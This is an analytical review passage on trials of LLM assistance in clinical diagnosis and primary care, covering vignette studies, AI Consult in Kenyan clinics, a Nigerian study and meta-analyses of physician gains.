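Healy and colleagues tried to replicate the American diagnosis result in *Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical Reasoning*. They asked 22 UK physicians structured questions about four vignettes. Each physician had an LLM for two vignettes and conventional resources for the other two. Scores averaged 73.7% with the LLM and 66.3% without it (P = 0.001). But the assisted physicians scored 21.3 points below the LLM alone, which implies that the LLM scored about 95%.

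According to the interaction logs, physicians put only 30% of the case questions directly to the LLM. If they had matched its score of 95% on those questions and got their usual 66.3% on the rest, their average would have been 0.30 × 95 + 0.70 × 66.3 = 74.9%, close to their actual 73.7%. Not asking could therefore explain nearly all of the gap between their score and the LLM's. However, physicians probably asked about the questions they found hardest, where the LLM had more to add. If so, they should have gained more than this, and they must have ignored or misused some of its answers.

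The benefit also varied between physicians, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points around an average gain of about 7. If this spread reflects real differences and the gains follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of physicians did no better or did worse with the LLM. Healy and colleagues recommend training doctors to use the LLM and building it into their work so that they consult it by default.

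Goh and colleagues suggested that better prompts might have raised the doctors' scores in the American diagnosis trial. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, tested part of this explanation with the chat logs from both American trials, which covered 95 diagnostic cases and 158 management cases. They sorted the doctors' prompts into four types:

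- copying in the whole case
- copying in selected parts
- summarising the case in the doctor's own words
- typing short queries, as in a search engine

Doctors most often copied in the whole case or typed short queries. Those who copied in the whole case gave GPT-4 the same facts the researchers had given it, but they scored no higher than the others, so missing information is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. However, the doctors chose their own approach, and those who pasted everything may have been the ones who found the case hardest. Siden and colleagues also could not classify the doctors' instructions to GPT-4 from the logs, so better instructions might still help.

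Logs from the diagnosis trial contain few signs that doctors avoided the chatbot altogether. On four of the six cases, one or two doctors did not use it. In interviews, some physicians said they had left out details because they feared overwhelming ChatGPT. One wrote summaries because pasting in the case felt like outsourcing the thinking.

In REFINe, everyone saw GPT-5's suggestions, so neither poor prompting nor failure to ask can explain the gap between the participants and GPT-5 alone. Bentegeac and colleagues found that participants rejected the right diagnosis in 93 cases. If they had accepted it in those cases, the assisted arm would have got about 92% of its cases right. That is well above the 77.1% reported for GPT-5 alone, so the 77.1% probably comes from a different set of answers, unless GPT-5 did unusually badly on the cases that participants solved unaided. Either way, rejected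 advice is enough to account for the whole gap.

Kerman, Siden and colleagues (2026), in *I Double Checked It with My Own Knowledge*, offer an explanation for such rejections. They interviewed 22 American generalists who had each worked through three mock cases with ChatGPT. The physicians said they checked its output against their own knowledge and experience, and they trusted it less when it gave no references. This is a sensible way to catch errors about familiar diseases, but doctors who miss a diagnosis because they know little about the disease, and who could benefit most from the advice, will also have trouble recognising the correct diagnosis in a chatbot's reply.

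Doctors' impressions of the advice are also a poor guide to its value. The physicians Siden and colleagues interviewed generally disliked GPT-4's replies on management cases, which they found too broad, and relied more on their own experience. Yet the management trial is the one American trial in which access to GPT-4 clearly raised scores.

Scoring probably exaggerates the gap between doctors and the model in some trials. The rubric in the American diagnosis trial gave most of its points for written reasoning rather than the final diagnosis. A busy doctor may leave out findings that seem obvious, while an LLM usually completes every field. GPT-4's median score was 18 percentage points higher than the doctors' median, a difference of three or four of the roughly 20 rubric points per case. The doctors could have lost those points without choosing a worse diagnosis.

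However, incomplete writing cannot explain the gap in REFINe or the AMIE study, because both measured whether the right diagnosis was on the list. The management rubric also did not automatically favour the model, since GPT-4 alone scored no better on it than doctors using GPT-4. The evidence suggests that the gap arises mainly because doctors ask the model too little when use is optional and reject too much of its advice when they see it. Rubrics add to the apparent gap in some trials, and poor prompting is the explanation with the least support.

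### Whether the model should work alone

The trials suggest that when an accurate model and a doctor disagree about a complete written case, the model is more often right, so a doctor should need a good reason to overrule it. This conclusion is narrower than saying that doctors should be left out if they lower the model's score.

A model's standalone score still depends on clinicians' work. Before GPT-4 received a vignette, a doctor had questioned and examined the patient, ordered tests and decided which findings to record. Researchers had then edited the case, chosen the questions and written the prompt. Without a clinician, someone else, most likely the patient, would have to do this work.

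heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* describes an experiment that tested how well members of the public do this. The models alone identified at least one relevant illness in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in at most 34.5%, while a control group that could use any other aid, such as an internet search, managed 47%. The models had the knowledge, but it did not reach the people who needed it. These participants had no medical training, so the result says little about doctors, but it is strong evidence against treating a vignette score as a forecast of how a model would do with patients.

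Clinicians' opinions can also improve the model's own answers. *Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* reports that models did better when researchers gave them the pooled diagnoses of several residents. Lopez and colleagues found that expert opinions also helped, although flawed opinions made the models worse.

### Emergency records and newer models

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared o1, an OpenAI model released in December 2024, with two attending physicians in internal medicine. All three read the same unedited records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital, which removed one of the model's usual advantages. Each could list up to five diagnoses at three points in the patient's care, and two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

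| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The percentages show how often the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it. At triage, o1's list met this standard for 51 patients, and the physicians' lists did for 42 and 38. o1's lead was widest at triage, when the record held the least information. At admission, it was only two patients ahead of the better physician.

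This is much better evidence than an edited vignette, but clinicians had still collected all the information. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the triage record included the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. The later records included the emergency doctor's reasoning and then the admitting team's assessment and plan. A model that names the disease after reading another doctor's assessment has given a good second opinion but has not replaced the first. The physicians compared with the model were also unable to see or question the patient, as they normally would.

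The sample included only patients admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care, so it left out everyone sent home. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and note that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them, as well as diagnose the disease. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro makes a similar objection to the press release, which described the results as emergency room decisions.

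Other research is less favourable to models working with incomplete information. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 models on 29 cases revealed in stages. With the full data, they gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time, according to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*. The two results are compatible because a list can contain the true diagnosis, which was enough for o1 to succeed, and still omit others that a doctor should consider. Medical students graded these answers against a reference manual, and failing by that standard does not show that a doctor would have done better.

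Brodeur and colleagues also gave the cases from the two American trials to o1-preview, an early version of o1. On the diagnosis cases, its median score was 97%, compared with 92% for GPT-4. On the management cases, it was 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4, 41% for doctors with GPT-4 and 34% for doctors with conventional resources. The near tie on management cases between GPT-4 and the doctors who used it was therefore specific to GPT-4.

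The 89% needs some caution because different graders marked o1-preview's answers and the doctors'. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by allenlimd, gives an example of how the rubric favours long answers. One question on weight loss offers 19 points across 22 items, and a scan of the abdomen earns the same single point as asking whether the patient can afford food. This could explain part of o1-preview's lead, but probably not why it scored twice as high as GPT-4 under the same rubric. The diagnosis result is also weaker than it looks because it is based on one answer to each of six cases. Even a 20-point lead over the control doctors had an interval from −0.4 to 40.9.

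Newer models have since replaced o1 as well, so most of the trials in the first table tested much worse advice than doctors can get today. Better advice should raise assisted scores, because clinicians will have more errors corrected and fewer right answers challenged. But it will not necessarily bring them level with the model. GPT-5 was the most recent model in the table, and clinicians who saw its suggestions still scored about 20 points below it. As models improve, they make fewer errors for a doctor to catch, and a doctor who overrules them as often as before will more often be wrong to do so.

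## Trials in working clinics

The model o1 often named the right disease from emergency records, but no patient received different care because of its answers. Vignette trials also end when the clinician gives an answer or a plan. A patient benefits from an LLM only if the clinician acts on the advice, the patient can follow the new plan, and the change matters for that illness. A cold clears up whether or not the clinician prescribes a needless antibiotic, so a tool can improve decisions without changing outcomes.

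Researchers therefore have to choose what to measure. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between results that are easier to attribute to the LLM and results, such as deaths, that matter more to patients but have many other causes. Of two large studies of the same tool in Kenya, one looked mainly for errors in clinicians' notes, and the other followed patients to see whether their treatment had failed.

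### AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma in clinical medicine instead of a medical degree. Penda introduced the first version of its tool, AI Consult, in February 2024. Clinicians had to press a button to get feedback, and its use reached only about 60% of visits.

The second version, released in January 2025, runs automatically. When a clinician finishes typing in one part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, and moves to another, the software sends everything entered so far, except the patient's name, to GPT-4o. The prompt includes a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of each level of alert. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.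 Red opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can then leave the plan unchanged.

One reason for small gains on vignettes is that doctors often don't consult the model. Running GPT-4o in the background removes this problem, but its comments are based on the clinician's own notes and diagnosis, so a poor history can make them wrong.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives a best-case example of the tool's use. A clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

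### Fewer errors in clinicians' notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study is therefore close to a cluster-randomised trial, although Penda ran it as a staged rollout to improve quality. Fifty-seven clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

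The error rates come from a much smaller random sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes without knowing who had used the tool. They rated each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover visits from 1 March onwards, after clinicians had spent a month getting used to the tool.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction | Relative reduction in the first month |
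|---|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) |

The error rates in the table are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. Adjusting for clustering by clinician barely changed the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors.

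Raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. Yet when Penda telephoned patients eight days later, only 4.3% of those whose clinician did not have the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those whose clinician had it (P = 0.23). Fewer than 40% of patients answered, so this is weak evidence about the tool, but it suggests that most patients recover, or at least feel better, despite the kinds of error the raters counted. Patients' own reports can also mislead. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medicines (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

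Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement like this tends to hide a real difference rather than create one. A bigger concern is that the raters saw only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. By the end of the study, their notes averaged about 600 characters, compared with 490 for clinicians without it. If a clinician had always asked about allergies but began recording the answer only after a red alert, the raters would see an improvement even though the patient's care had not changed.

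Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the notes, and its ratings showed a larger reduction in treatment errors (21.5%). They acknowledge that this could be because an LLM was rating notes that clinicians had written under another LLM's supervision.

Ten of the paper's 18 authors worked at Penda and seven at OpenAI, whose model the tool uses. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians on the panel. Hiding the groups from the raters reduced the risk of bias, but both organisations had an interest in a favourable result.

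Penda also worked hard to get clinicians to use the tool. In the first weeks, the last alert was still red at the end of 35% to 40% of visits in both groups, even though the control clinicians could not see the alerts, so the tool was changing very little. Penda's managers then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote it, coached individual clinicians, and told each one how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. Penda had also fixed a fault that delayed the alerts. The share of visits ending with a red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

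Korom and colleagues conclude that the tool had a significantly greater effect once this campaign began. The published intervals support that only weakly for treatment errors, where the reduction grew from 4.3% to 12.7% but the change has a P value of about 0.07. Control clinicians got no comparable coaching, so the main results measure the combined effect of the tool and the campaign. A clinic that only installed the software should probably expect a smaller effect.

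### A trial that followed patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the tool without that campaign. They randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it. These officers saw 9,691 patients in the trial between 22 April and 16 July 2025, and the main analysis included 9,347 of them. Control officers had the same electronic record and their usual sources of information.

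The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two physicians from an independent panel of six then judged each reported event. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which officers had the tool.

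The trial was considerably more independent than the earlier study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and OpenAI had no role in it, although OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing AI Consult. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08 (P = 0.13). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, so the adjusted result points in the opposite direction from the percentages. The unadjusted ratio is easy to calculate from the numbers of patients whose treatment did and did not fail:

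Crude odds ratio = (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08

The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two arms' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. Korom and colleagues had split the clinicians evenly within each clinic, but in this trial the balance varied widely. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. The numbers were 90 and 585 at Pipeline, and 329 and 24 at Kawangware. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the assisted arm will have more failures even if the tool helps.

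A hypothetical example with two clinics shows how this works:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 30 of 1,500 (2.0%) |

Patients do better with the tool in each clinic, but the tool looks harmful in the combined figures because two thirds of the assisted patients went to the clinic with the higher failure rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Adjusting for clinic avoids this problem by comparing patients with others at the same clinic.

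The model also adjusted for the individual officer, which limits the influence of a few busy officers. In the crude figures, an officer with 300 patients counts as much as three officers with 100 each, so one such officer with poor results could change the outcome of the comparison. Because each officer was in only one arm, the adjustment can't compare the same officer's patients with and without the tool.

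The adjusted ratio is the better estimate, but it depends heavily on the statistical model because there were only 196 failures, or about two per officer. In a further analysis by clinic, estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the method makes such agreement more likely by pulling each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool led to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial did not demonstrate a benefit, and the higher crude percentage is not good evidence of harm.

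If the estimate of five per 1,000 were right, the tool would prevent one failure for every 200 patients. GPT-4o cost about four US cents per patient, so each prevented failure would cost about eight dollars in model fees. Even a benefit that small would be well worthwhile, so it matters whether the trial was large enough to detect it.

### How many patients a trial needs

The usual formula for comparing two percentages, with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the 5% significance level, is

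Patients per arm = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 patients per arm. A fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is roughly what the adjusted result suggests, takes about 10,800.

Clustering raises the number of patients a trial needs. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 and expected to lose 10% of patients. On the same assumptions, detecting the smaller difference would require about 18,000 patients per arm, nearly four times as many as they enrolled. Their trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

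The paper attributes the trial's limited precision partly to fewer failures than expected, but the control arm had the 2% failure rate assumed in planning. The optimistic assumption was that the tool would halve that rate.

The results of the earlier study show why the tool was unlikely to halve the rate of treatment failure. Suppose clinicians' errors cause half of all failures. If the tool prevents 13% of errors, it prevents 6.5% of failures, and the rate falls from 2.0% to 1.87%. Detecting that drop would take about 176,000 patients per arm, before allowing for clustering. The one-half share is a guess, but any plausible share would still require a very large trial.

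Deaths and hospital admissions were even rarer, affecting 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it (odds ratio 0.77, interval 0.30 to 1.94). By the same formula, detecting a reduction of a quarter would take about 60,000 patients per arm. The trial's advisers concluded that detecting modest differences in these events would require more than 100,000 patients, and the investigators decided not to extend the trial. The investigators did not attribute any serious event to the tool, but the trial was far too small to rule out rare harms.

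Several features of the trial could also have hidden a benefit. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in the same clinics. Unless the researchers took the earlier groups into account, perhaps half of the control officers had just spent up to 11 weeks working with the alerts. Korom and colleagues had found that clinicians who worked with the alerts learned to avoid triggering red ones, and the share of visits that triggered one at the first check fell from 45% to 35%. If the control officers kept those habits, the trial would have understated the tool's effect. Penda also audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback, which leaves less room for improvement than in most Kenyan clinics.

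The 14-day limit keeps the trial from measuring some of the most valuable things the tool could do. If Njeri had sent the baby with the heart defect home, his cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, and a trial like this one would have recorded a successful treatment. The same applies to high blood pressure, which may do no visible harm for years.

### Better notes and unheeded alerts

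Physicians on the panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis (interval 1.28 to 2.36), the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and the completeness of the note (1.24 to 2.27). *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a release from NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial, presents these results as better decision-making. The decisions may have improved, but officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so the ratings cannot establish whether the decisions were better or only better described.

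The trial found little change in the specific actions it measured. Officers with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, to diagnose high blood pressure or to identify malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients and could easily have missed an effect. Antibiotic spending was 15 cents per patient lower with the tool, more than the four cents GPT-4o cost. However, this was one of several comparisons the researchers added after the trial.

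The clearest finding is that officers often did not fully follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in another 424. It considered the advice unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42 cases and was neutral about the other 40. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They therefore did not fully follow it in at least 723 of the 918 cases where it was good. The panel judged the officer's decision unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases.

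This is large-scale underreliance, as in REFINe, but with real patients. The 71.6% figure may overstate the problem because the panel judged from records. An officer might have known that a drug was out of stock or that the patient could not afford a test, but not written it down.

The design of the alerts may also contribute. At the start of the earlier study, nearly half of visits triggered a red alert at the first check, and at that rate red no longer signals an emergency. An officer who leaves many alerts unresolved and sees no patient come to harm may reasonably conclude that alerts can wait. Alerts also sometimes arrive after the officer has told the patient the plan. Penda's testers found it awkward to go back on a plan in front of the patient, so Penda moved the checks earlier in the visit.

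During the first month of the earlier study, AI Consult issued several red alerts about an infant with low oxygen levels, recommending oxygen and another examination of the infant's breathing. The infant died. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because the pop-ups did not yet appear reliably.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found the same reluctance to make changes among clinicians using the original push-button version. Physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. In 62% of them, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice, even though they had asked for it. Their first notes contained a safety concern in 547 visits, and they fully or partly removed the risk in 118 of these (22%). By contrast, 67 of the system's 115 harmful recommendations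 (58%) appeared in the final notes.

The paper concludes that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. A simpler explanation than automation bias is that clinicians mostly stuck to their first decisions, which would account for both percentages. The researchers reviewed the recommendations they had classed as major safety concerns and found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician could "follow" that advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice meant changing the plan. The study had no control group, so it cannot show how often clinicians would have corrected themselves.

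The two later studies found different effects on visit length. Korom and colleagues found a median of 16.4 minutes per visit with the tool and 13.0 without it, an increase of about a quarter, with the extra time concentrated in visits with many alerts. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, the median was 11 minutes in both arms. The two studies may have measured different parts of the visit. Alternatively, officers in the trial, who were not coached to resolve their alerts, may have spent less time on them and made less use of the advice.

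Hospital staff may also lose interest in a tool after the first few weeks. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) reports a pilot of SHAKED, a system built on several LLMs, in an emergency department. Staff integrated it safely into their work but used it less and less over four weeks. A month before the pilot's results appeared, the developers told a newspaper that SHAKED cut the time needed to admit a patient by an hour, according to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026). The pilot was an early-stage evaluation, not a randomised trial. A Google study in which a chatbot took histories from 98 patients was not randomised either and had no comparison group, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

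### Judgments by physicians who saw the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) checked health workers' plans against the patients themselves instead of the notes. The study took place in two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, with 21 community health workers. These workers have a three-year diploma and may be the only clinicians patients see in understaffed public clinics. Each health worker questioned and examined a patient, wrote a plan, received an LLM's comments on it and wrote a revised plan.

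A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient from scratch and treated them, so neither of the health worker's plans affected care. Later, the physician rated both plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. In the first weeks, physicians always saw the unassisted plan first because of a software error, so the ratings come only from later patients.

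After receiving the LLM's advice, health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. In 95% of visits, they said the LLM had helped them provide better care, but the physicians who had seen the patients mostly disagreed.

| Who judged the plans | Patients | Plans with an error, before advice | Change after advice, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
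| Treating physicians | 450 | 64.2% | −0.9 (−4.0 to 2.2) |
| Treating physicians, selected patients | 59 | 93.2% | −3.6 (−13.0 to 5.8) |
| Academic physicians, same selected patients | 59 | 63.4% | −15.8 (−24.4 to −7.2) |

The advice slightly reduced the share of plans that lacked a needed medicine, by 2.5 percentage points from 38.3%. But health workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless. The share of plans that risked long-term harm fell from 8.6% to 7.7%, a change that could be due to chance.

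The academic physicians, who never met the patients, saw a much larger improvement. The researchers had chosen those 59 cases because the treating physician had rated the first plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently, so the cases are not typical. On some questions, the two groups agreed better than the table suggests. For long-term harm, the academic physicians saw a fall of 8.4 points and the treating physicians saw one of 6.5, though with a much wider interval. They differed most on which plan would do less harm, with the academic physicians clearly favouring the revised plan and the treating physicians, if anything, leaning towards the original.

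### Why a better plan on paper may not fit the patient

An LLM that comments on a clinical note can use only the information in that note. Suppose a health worker records a fever and a headache and plans to treat malaria. The LLM recommends testing first and adds advice about when the patient should return. The revised plan is safer and more complete, and anyone reading the note would prefer it. But if the patient has a urinary infection and the health worker never asked about pain when urinating, both plans miss the infection, and only someone who has talked to the patient will know.

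Missing information is a serious concern for the error ratings in the study by Korom and colleagues, since their raters had only the clinicians' notes. It is a weaker explanation for the disagreement in Nigeria, where the academic physicians could also read the treating physician's notes and the test results. Abaluck and colleagues tested the effect of missing information by giving the LLM the health worker's plan together with the physician's account of the symptoms and examination. The LLM then gave somewhat better advice on tests, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's, so poor history-taking was only part of the problem.

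The disagreement seems to have come largely from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM led health workers to change these patients' plans, and the academic physicians judged those changes more favorably than the treating physicians did. The treating physicians may have known that the patients had come about something else and were unlikely to take daily tablets for years, or the academic physicians, who had more training, may have been right about the long-term danger.

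Laboratory tests avoid this dispute, and they also gave little support to the advice. After reading it, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which was useful in a dry season when only 2.6% of patients tested positive. They also dropped one that would have been positive, although the LLM had said to confirm a positive result before treating. The health worker removed the test and kept the drug. For anaemia, they added 27 tests and found one case. About 11% of all patients in the anaemia screening had abnormal results, so testing 27 at random would have found about three. These numbers are too small to prove that the advice was worse than chance, but they give no sign that it helped health workers choose the right patients to test. The share of patients who got the wrong treatment for one of the three conditions hardly changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%.

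The treating physicians missed most of the anaemia too, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of quality, but it still helps show how health workers handled the advice. The LLM recommended an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Just over half would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and about a third would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second. They were selective, but they were almost as likely to follow bad advice as good, much as in the simulated consultations in Madrid.

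Epocrates, a reference service for doctors, suggests that future trials may need to measure the process of care, because measuring clinical events requires so many patients. The Nigerian results show that the choice of process measure can determine a trial's result. Ratings of notes are cheap and can detect small differences, but they reward thorough writing. It is harder to measure whether patients with confirmed infections received the right drug, but this measure is closer to what matters to patients and would still require far fewer of them than a trial of deaths or hospital admissions.

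## Reviews that pool the studies

Few of the trials described so far were large enough to detect a modest benefit. A meta-analysis combines several studies into a weighted average in which the more precise studies count for more. If ten trials had each found the same result as the American diagnosis trial, a gain of 2 points with an interval from −4 to 8, the pooled interval would run from about 0.1 to 3.9. That would be fair evidence of a small benefit, even though each trial was inconclusive on its own.

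Pooling reduces only the error due to chance. If every study gives assisted clinicians a second look at the case and the control group only one, the average will precisely estimate the combined effect of the assistance and the second look, not the effect of the assistance alone. An average can also mix different comparisons. If one study finds a gain of 20 points over memory and another finds a gain of 2 points over a search engine, the average of 11 points is wrong for both comparisons. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* points out that refusing to pool does not solve this, because describing very different studies in words is just as difficult and can be more subjective.

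### Thousands of studies, few trials

In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to sort through the research because more than three new papers were appearing each day, too many for people to keep up with. They found 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025.

| Kind of study | Number | Share of all studies |
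|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Examination-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |
| Prospective randomised trials within that last group | 19 | 0.4% |

The 19 trials are not all the trials that compare clinicians with and without an LLM, and not all of them necessarily make that comparison. Chen and colleagues covered every clinical use, including communication with patients and patient education, which made up 17% of tasks, but most randomised trials on vignettes would presumably count as simulated scenarios. At least a quarter of all the studies had samples smaller than 30, and OpenAI's models made up 65.7% of the models evaluated.

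In 1,046 direct comparisons, the LLM outperformed humans 33% of the time. The other two thirds include human wins and any ties. The result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the humans had, so the 33% figure averages very different comparisons. Realism takes several forms, and not every form removes a model's advantage, since o1 still outperformed two physicians on unedited emergency records. These comparisons set models against people, so they do not show whether clinicians improve when they consult a model.

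### A pooled gain of 0.20

Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies, published between January 2020 and June 2025, that compared physicians' diagnostic accuracy with and without an LLM. The 498 physicians, who included residents and attendings, made 7,274 case evaluations. The models included GPT-4 and AMIE. Physicians were more accurate with an LLM, with a Hedges' g of 0.20 (interval 0.12 to 0.29).

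Hedges' g expresses a difference between two groups in standard deviations, which lets reviewers combine studies that used different scales:

g = J × (mean with the LLM − mean without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary within the groups. J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects the ratio, which otherwise tends to be too large in small samples. With 50 participants, J is about 0.98. A positive g favours the assisted group, and zero means no difference.

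Goh and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of about 16 points when planning their diagnosis trial. On such a test, a g of 0.20 equals about 3 points (0.20 × 16), with an interval from about 2 to 5. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average assisted doctor would score higher than 58% of unassisted doctors, compared with 50% if the LLM made no difference.

The number of points a given g represents depends on the standard deviation of the scores. When each diagnosis is simply right or wrong and half are right, the standard deviation is 50 points, so a g of 0.20 equals 10 points. It also matters whether a study calculates the standard deviation from single cases or from each doctor's average, because averages vary less. With five cases per doctor and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, a standard deviation of 16 points between cases becomes about 8.5 between doctors' averages. The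 same gain of 3.2 points is then a g of 0.20 by the first method and about 0.38 by the second. The figure of "about 3 points" therefore applies to one kind of test and doesn't predict the gain at every hospital.

Experiments in other fields have found larger gains. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for, read and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and found an average gain of g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) over people working alone. Smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by a g of 0.35. Clinicians are therefore not unusual in improving with assistance but still falling short of the model.

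### An average of two studies

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reached a much less certain conclusion from research covering an overlapping period. They searched four databases up to 28 June 2025, found ten peer-reviewed studies and pooled each outcome separately, in its own units.

| Outcome | Studies | Average effect of the LLM | Confidence interval |
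|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | Risk ratio 1.59 | 0.08 to 32.74 |
| Composite diagnosis and management score | 2 | +4.88 points | 0.65 to 9.12 |
| Time | 3 | +0.4 minutes | −4.18 to 4.97 |

A risk ratio of 1.59 means that assisted clinicians were right 1.59 times as often as unassisted clinicians. The interval runs from one twelfth as often to 33 times, but the upper limit is usually impossible. For example, if unassisted clinicians are right half the time, the ratio cannot exceed 2. The time result is also too imprecise to show that LLMs make no difference, since it is compatible with saving four minutes or losing almost five.

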